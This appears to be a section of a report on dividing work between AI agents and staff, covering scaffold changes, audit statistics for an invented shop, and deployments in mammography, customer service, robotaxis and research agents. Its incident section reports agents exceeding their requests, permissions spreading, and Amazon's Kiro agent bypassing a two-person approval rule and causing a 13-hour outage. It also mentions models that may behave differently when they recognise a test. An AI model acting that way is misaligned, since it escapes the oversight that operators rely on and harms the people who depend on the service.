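An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, held the model fixed and tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent's scaffold. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time. Part of that range is chance, because the two attempts at a task had different results 12.3% of the time, which would make the best and worst of 35 identical releases differ by about 10 percentage points.

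Scaffolds change much more often than models. Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined five, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and note that most coding agents update themselves or press users to update. Performance also depends on the scaffold. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), GPT-5.4 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in another scaffold, OpenCode. Within Codex, the older GPT-5.3-Codex slightly outperformed GPT-5.4. A record of failures therefore applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold, tools and instructions.

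New instructions can make an agent fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents' results on office tasks with and without "skills", which are written procedures for particular kinds of work. Across 18 combinations of agent, benchmark and skill library, the agents gained 553 successes with skills and lost 324. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these changes are noise. But in 14 of the 81 losses examined closely, the agent never opened a skill, and the skill's description alone seems to have changed what it did. If the shop writes new instructions for disputed charges, it should therefore retest refunds and address changes as well.

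#### What 695 incidents suggest about autonomy

Changing how much an agent may do alone can change how it fails. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this through reported incidents. They used product names, tags and words in titles to search two public collections of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in total. After removing duplicates and cases that didn't involve a failure between a deployed agent and people, they had 695 incidents.

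Two of the researchers drafted categories from 200 of the incidents, revised the categories with colleagues over more than 16 rounds, and then coded all 695 incidents. They rated autonomy as low if a person took part in each of the agent's contributions (453 incidents) and high if the agent worked alone between points of human involvement (242 incidents). An incident can belong to several of the 12 failure modes.

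| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| During the work | People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| During the work | People can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| During the work | People can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
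| During the work | The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| After an error | Nobody notices before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| After an error | People notice but have no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| After an error | An attempt to stop the agent or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
| After an error | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts from its role | 43 | 13 |
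| Over time | Permissions spread beyond their original purpose | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | People come to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

The counts show what people reported publicly, not how often each failure happens. Wang and colleagues checked their search by reading 280 of the records it had left out. They found 23 that belonged in the study, and all of them fitted the existing categories.

They argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement, whether a person is involved before the step that matters, and whether anyone can undo the result. In one incident, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated permissions while fixing a bug. This let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve production changes, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

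The incidents illustrate the argument but don't test it, because they involve different products doing different work. A direct test would run one model on the same tasks with and without an approval step. In the shop, if an employee approves each refund before payment, correcting a wrong amount takes a minute. Without that step, the agent makes the same mistakes at the same rate, but each one costs the shop $40. A good record under supervision therefore isn't enough to justify removing the supervision.

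### When the mix of requests shifts

A change in the number of requests per class doesn't affect the agent's failure rates, but it can overwhelm the staff. If multi-item refunds double in January, about 16 requests an hour will reach a team of three that can complete only 12, even if the router makes no mistakes. The shop then needs more staff but can keep the same classes.

A change within a class is harder to notice. Suppose the shop starts delivering to parcel lockers, and a fifth of the 2,500 monthly address changes now involve one. Agent A still fails on 2% of ordinary address changes, but on 42% of those involving lockers. The failure rate for the whole class rises from 2% to 10%, although neither the agent nor the router has changed.

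### When the tests never matched real use

A test can also give a misleading failure rate from the start. Rabanser and colleagues cite three agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in public, including a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. The shop's tests might use clear, complete messages, while its customers write in fragments and attach the wrong photograph.

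Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as the UK's AI Security Institute cautioned about its exercises with GPT-6 Astra. That caution doesn't show how large the effect is or which way it goes. A model that suspects a test might follow rules more carefully, or it might take more risks because it assumes nothing is real.

The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by using copies of real requests instead of invented customers with names like "Test User 1". It can't be sure this works, so it also needs to compare test results with results from live work. If the agent fails on 2% of address changes in testing and 10% in live work, the shop should rely on the 10% figure, whatever the reason for the gap.

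### Keeping the division up to date

#### Audits and alarms

The basic tool is a monthly audit, in which someone checks the outcomes of a random sample of the tasks left to the agent. Error messages and complaints can't replace it. Kim, for example, describes an application that kept running after its model had been shut down and identified every dog as a golden retriever.

Suppose the shop audits 100 address changes a month. It should expect 2 failures when the rate is 2% and 10 when the rate is 10%, but the number will vary by chance. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of *k* or more failures among *n* audited tasks is:

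P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ C(n, i) fⁱ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to k − 1

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* tasks from *n*. An alarm at 6 or more failures sounds in 1.5% of months when the rate is 2%, and in 94% of months when the rate is 10%. Other thresholds give these results:

| Alarm sounds at | Rate still 2% | Rate now 5% | Rate now 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more failures | 14% | 74% | 99% |
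| 5 or more | 5.1% | 56% | 98% |
| 6 or more | 1.5% | 38% | 94% |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 13% | 79% |

With the threshold at 6, a single class has a false alarm about once in five years. A company with 20 such classes has one about every three months, so it may prefer to raise the threshold or take a second sample before it acts. A rise to 5% is harder to detect and would typically take two or three months to set off the alarm.

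Each class needs its own sample and its own alarm. A sample of 100 requests drawn from all three of Agent A's easy classes would include only about 29 address changes.

The audit of address changes costs $200 a month, at $2 per check. The rise in the failure rate from 2% to 10% adds 200 failures a month, which cost $8,000.

An alarm is a reason to read the failures before deciding whether to move the whole class to people. At a 10% failure rate, an address change costs $4.50 with the agent and $10 with staff, so moving the whole class would cost an extra $13,750 a month. Reading the failures will show the shop that about eight in ten involve parcel lockers. It can then make parcel-locker changes a separate class and give only those to staff, which saves $3,650 a month. For rare, severe failures with a hard limit, one confirmed case should be enough to withdraw the agent's permission until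 somebody finds the cause.

#### Trials in the classes people hold

Audits don't cover disputed charges, because the router never sends them to the agent. The shop could have the agent attempt 20 requests a month from each class that people handle, using a test copy of the shop's system. This would cost about $50 per class.

Twenty requests are too few to justify moving a class, but enough to show when a larger test is worthwhile. Suppose the shop runs the larger test whenever the agent fails on 5 or fewer of the 20. An agent that still fails on half of the multi-item refunds will trigger it only 2% of the time, while one that now fails on 10% will trigger it 99% of the time.

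#### Retesting before an update

Before switching to a new model or scaffold, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same recorded requests and compare the results for each class of task. The old version's results show the quality the shop has been accepting. The company in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* uses the model it is replacing as a baseline in this way. It also found it hard to judge a new model fairly with a prompt written for the old one, so the shop may need to adapt its instructions before the comparison.

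*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar routine for industrial plants. Operators keep the model version fixed, log it with every decision and replay recorded faults before accepting an update. They accept it only if the resulting actions pass an independent check, not because the text resembles the old output. The shop should likewise check whether the refund was right. It should also add recent requests to the recorded set regularly, or the set will miss newer kinds of request, such as those involving parcel lockers.

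*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: an operator suspends an agent as soon as the provider changes the model and reinstates it only after the new version passes validation. This seems sensible for work that can wait, but in the shop it would send about 62 requests an hour to three employees. The shop would do better to finish the test while the old version is still running, which depends on how much notice the provider gives. Kim found that for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of moves to another model happened after the shutdown. For one OpenAI service with a year's notice, the figure was 13%.

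If the new version is better overall but worse in one class, the shop can assign that class to staff or keep using the old version for it until the provider retires that version. Choosing a version for each request is less promising. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of questions most at risk back to the old model, and accuracy clearly improved in only one of three cases.

#### Moving a class in either direction

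Suppose a new model appears to have cut Agent A's failure rate on multi-item refunds from 50% to 10%. The shop could use these rules:

- **To the agent:** move the class if the agent fails on at most 16 of 100 new requests in the test copy and then does equally well on a month of live requests, limited to a tenth of the class.
- **Back to people:** move the class if a monthly audit of 100 requests finds 24 or more failures.
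- **In between:** leave the class where it is and keep checking.

The break-even failure rate is 23.75%. An agent at that rate would pass the first test about 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the agent is cheaper. The shop returns the class to people with less certainty, as soon as its best estimate of the failure rate is above break-even. The gap between the two thresholds, 16 and 24, also keeps the class from moving back and forth with every chance result.

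One reason for this difference is that the possible losses are larger than the possible gains. Giving a request to a perfect agent instead of an employee saves $9.50, while giving it to an agent that always fails costs an extra $30.50. Another reason is that if the shop tests many classes and moves the ones with the best results, some of those results will have been lucky.

The most important reason is probably that moving work to the agent is hard to reverse once the staff have gone. Suppose the test was misleading and the agent still fails on half of the live refunds. If the shop has moved the whole class, it loses $10,500 in the month before it notices, and the same in each of the two months it needs to hire and train replacements. With a live trial on a tenth of the class, it loses only $1,050.

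If the agent really does fail on only 10% of multi-item refunds, each one it handles saves $5.50, so leaving 900 with staff during the trial month costs $4,950. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that the test was misleading is above about 14%. A company that keeps its staff available can be less careful, because if the shop could take the class back immediately, that chance would have to be above 34%.

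Strict rules also keep some classes with people for too long. An agent that fails on 15% of multi-item refunds would save the shop $3,500 a month, but it fails the 100-request test about a third of the time. When the result is close, the shop can reduce this loss by repeating the test with a larger sample, since another 100 requests in the test copy cost only about $250.

Taking a class back can be expensive too, especially a large and easy one. If the shop gave all address changes to staff after a false alarm, it would pay an extra $21,750 a month and add about 16 requests an hour to a team that can complete 12. While it investigates, it could instead have someone check each address change before it takes effect. That would cost about $5,000 a month at $2 per check, though the shop would have to borrow people from other departments.

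## What deployments that divide work between AI and people have shown

The online shop example is invented and includes far more detail about its agent than most real operators publish about theirs. Real deployments in breast-cancer screening, customer service, driverless taxis and AI research also divide work between AI and people. The main questions for each are how the operator divides the work, how much of it the AI does, how errors and human workload change, and who measured the results.

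### Breast-cancer screening

In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this with using software to set how many radiologists read each one. Examinations with a low or intermediate risk score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

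The software only scores images, so it is not an agent, and a person reads every mammogram. It sorts images by the risk that the woman has cancer rather than by its own record of failure. If it misses a cancer and gives the image a low score, one person reads that image instead of two.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two arrangements, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The table also includes detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

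| Result | With the software | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancers* are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years after a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter most for judging the division of work because they are the cancers that the single reader and the software, working together, missed. The trial's main aim was to test whether they would increase.

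"Noninferior" means that interval cancers didn't increase by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13, so the trial doesn't show that the software reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates this result by reporting the 12% difference as a reduction.

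The higher sensitivity is better supported, since a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. However, the software group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Some would have become dangerous later, and some perhaps never. The European position paper notes that most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and cites this as a sign of real benefit. Results from later rounds would help to show whether finding them early was a benefit.

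*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Doctors called back 2.2% of women when they used the software and 2.0% when they didn't, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The best-known figure, a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload, comes from the same interim stage. Sending every mammogram to one reader instead of two would cut readings by 50%. If the 44% refers to readings, and leaving aside extra readings to settle disagreements, about 88% of the mammograms went to a single reader and 12% to two. The figure doesn't measure how much working time the hospitals saved, because a radiologist may spend longer on an image when reading alone or when the software has marked something.

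MASAI is the only one of the four cases with a randomised comparison, and Swedish cancer charities and public bodies funded it. But the software both set the number of readers and helped them find cancers, so the trial can't show whether reducing the number of readers would have been safe without that help. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and a high software score could send a case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This found more cancers than ordinary double reading, but it added the software as a third reader instead of replacing a radiologist.

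According to epocrates, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density. This gives a hospital little reason to restore double reading for all women of a certain age or density, though it doesn't rule out a smaller class of cases in which the software does badly.

### Customer service

Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), the largest recent survey of customer-service agents, reports that 74% of companies that had put an AI communications agent into service had rolled it back or shut it down at least once. Sinch sells communications services to companies, and it commissioned the survey, as ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* points out. The survey covered 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries and six industries, according to Carey's *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*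 (2026).

The question asked whether a company had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent "due to a governance failure". The possible answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of leaked personal or other data | 30.7% |
| Yes, because of hallucination or risk to the brand | 20.8% |
| Yes, because the company couldn't audit what the agent had done | 16.8% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
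| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3.0% |

Governance reasons dominate partly because the survey question offered no other kind, so a company that withdrew its agent from refunds because staff were cheaper would have had no obvious answer to choose. The survey also counts companies rather than requests, so the 74% would include a company that switched off one function for an afternoon as well as one that gave up on its agent altogether.

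The share of companies that withdrew an agent is therefore a poor measure of how often agents fail. It could include companies that were managing the division well. If the invented shop found that its agent was leaking addresses and stopped giving it address changes for a month, that would count as a rollback, while a shop that never checked would count as a success. Sinch makes a similar argument about its most surprising result, that 81% of companies with "fully mature" guardrails had withdrawn an agent. It thinks these companies notice more problems. That is plausible, but they may also have run more agents for longer, which would give them more chances to withdraw one.

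The companies' confidence in their own readiness did not distinguish those that had withdrawn an agent from those that had not. Ninety per cent said they were somewhat or very confident, and 75% of these had withdrawn an agent, almost exactly the share among all companies.

Selective fallback would prevent few of the leaks because they can happen in any class of request, as can actions outside an agent's authorised scope. Missing audit records are an obstacle to selective fallback because a company that can't reconstruct what its agent did can't work out which classes of request the agent fails at.

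The survey didn't cover what share of requests agents handled, whether companies moved some requests to staff and left the rest to agents, or what happened to customers afterwards. ITPro connects the results to an earlier analysis by Gartner, a research firm, which suggested that companies were backtracking on AI customer service and rehiring staff. Neither the survey nor the analysis shows whether the returning staff took over particular kinds of request.

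### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis divide the work between the AI and people at two points. Before a trip starts, fixed limits determine whether the car may drive it. During the trip, the car can request advice from a person.

#### Limits on where and when a car may drive

The limits make up the car's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves each company's domain and publishes a description of it. An application to carry passengers without a driver must include a map of the approved area. This is a strict form of routing by class, since the company can tell from a trip request whether the trip lies inside the area. Passengers who want to go elsewhere have to find a human driver or use other transport, such as a bus.

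Companies change their cars' operating domains as the cars improve, and California's Public Utilities Commission has asked whether they should have to submit a new 30-day attestation of on-road experience after changes such as a move onto freeways. Waymo (2026) opposed this for companies already in operation, arguing that their vehicles had established that experience. A good record on city streets is limited evidence about freeways, though the DMV would still have to approve the change.

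#### Advice from remote staff

In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and Waymo describe *remote assistance*, a form of escalation in which the AI gets help but keeps the task. When a vehicle meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, its software can send a question to a person. The person replies with information or a suggested path, and the software decides whether to follow it. The staff don't steer, and they don't watch vehicles between requests.

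Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that provide more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to 11,760 staff hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, even if all the staff were always busy. The AI therefore does nearly all the driving work, although the staff count excludes the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

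*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the senator's office, found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. In its letter, Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, and that the number per mile has fallen. It also says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies. Without the counts, outsiders can't tell whether the cars ask too readily or whether asking early is a worthwhile precaution.

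Errors are also hard to attribute to either the AI or the people. Waymo states, based on its own comparison, that over its first 127 million driverless miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That figure covers cars and remote staff working together within the approved limits, so it doesn't show how reliable the staff's advice is.

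According to the senator's report, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but in this case it followed the advice. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often remote workers are wrong, but it shows that a second decision-maker who can overrule the first won't necessarily catch the error.

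#### When many cars needed help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. A car could stay stopped at the intersection while it waited for an answer.

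The timeline combines Waymo's filing with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some signals go dark, and the cars cope without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reaching the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
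| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. In over 96% of cases the car drove on by itself, but people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion.

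The cars did fairly well at individual crossings, but the crossings were not independent of one another. If Waymo had about as many remote staff in December as it reported in February, it had one for every 12 cars that passed through the area, and those staff also served every other city.

The shortage then took up the time of people outside the company. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, totaling more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city was already answering about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, nearly all for other reasons. A fallback plan that counts only the operator's own staff would miss the time dispatchers spend on these calls.

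Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is difficult if each request concerns a single car and goes to whichever worker is free.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and it concluded afterwards that they no longer suited the size of its fleet. It now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a product director telling a city hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals.

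Waymo's change replaces many individual requests for human confirmation with one decision to let the AI handle a class of crossings. This seems reasonable, given how many dark signals the cars had already crossed. But some of the confirmations may have prevented bad crossings. The new rule will clearly reduce the queue of requests, but whether it also leads to more bad crossings depends on how many the confirmations prevented, which Waymo hasn't said.

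A self-driving vehicle needs something safe to do when no remote worker answers. Aurora's trucks are supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a remote worker doesn't reply. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection. In December, however, the connection was working but the staff were busy, so a number of cars waited where they were.

Mass stoppages can also begin with the AI. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 were affected. Police blamed a system failure. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. Better rules about when to ask for help would have eased the San Francisco backlog, but they don't help cars that can't move at all. Operators have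 to plan for both problems, and they need people who can reach the cars that can't move.

### Research and coding agents

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, in the least formal arrangement of the four. They choose what to delegate and step in when they see fit. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

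By some measures, agents do a large share of the work. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Agents wrote code, monitored training runs and gave technical help, but high-level planning made up very little of their output. People still decided which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI divides the work by type, but doesn't present this as a response to measured failures. People may want to make these decisions themselves.

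OpenAI also grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July. But in the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

This figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so it isn't a failure rate. If 60% of such tasks succeeded, for example, fewer than 30% would be successes with no intervention. An intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to an hour of debugging. Nobody knows how many of the assisted tasks would have failed without help, since a researcher may step in to save time or to change the goal.

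OpenAI judged the outcomes itself, using an AI classifier. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well have the most subtle failures. The researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents. If they learned over the year what agents were good at, success rates could have risen even if the models hadn't changed, though the tasks were apparently also becoming more complex.

Within these limits, the figures suggest that a task's length helps predict whether an agent will need help, but is a poor rule for deciding which tasks to send to people. OpenAI says that the need for steering grows with complexity. Sending every task over four hours to a person would avoid that steering, but people would then also have to do all the long tasks that agents completed with a little help.

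Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours, and steering an agent and checking its result takes one hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. Using the agent then takes the researcher 1 + 6(1 − *p*) hours on average, where *p* is the agent's chance of success with help. This is less than six hours whenever *p* is above one in six. The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure, and it leaves out computing costs. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

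A short task can take almost as long to check as to do. If the task takes ten minutes and the check takes eight, the agent must succeed more than 80% of the time to save any time. Long tasks can be good candidates for delegation even though agents fail at them more often, provided a person stays available and can check the result quickly. Task length should probably determine how much supervision a task gets, while the choice between agent and person should depend on other features.

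Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Troubleshooting seems to have moved from people to agents as a whole category of work, without anyone assigning it. These observations come from one company and don't show whether the agents' answers were as good as people's.

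### Routing by class and routing by individual risk

The operating limits of driverless taxis are the clearest case of routing tasks by class, but they don't test whether the classes are right. The cars carry no passengers outside their limits, so there are no outside results to compare with those inside. Waymo's blackout rule could be a better test, because its cars will encounter dark traffic signals again and the company has records from before the change. OpenAI's task groups come close to a record of failures by class, but its researchers didn't use them to route the work.

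MASAI and remote assistance both direct human attention case by case. In MASAI, the amount of human attention a woman's mammogram gets depends on a score computed from the image. A driverless taxi sends a person a question when it is uncertain. Good results from either are evidence that an AI system can direct people's attention to particular cases, but not that its failures fall into classes. The San Francisco outage shows how badly individual requests can work when many have the same cause. The Sinch survey tests neither kind of routing.

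MASAI came closest to measuring the whole arrangement, since interval cancers reflect errors by the software and the radiologists together, but it compared the arrangement only with ordinary double reading. None of the four cases compared a division by class with one that sent people the same amount of work chosen at random, which would show how much the classes contribute. None reported how often people and AI fail at the same tasks within the classes that people keep. An operator can therefore learn from these cases how a division might run, but not whether its own would be worthwhile.
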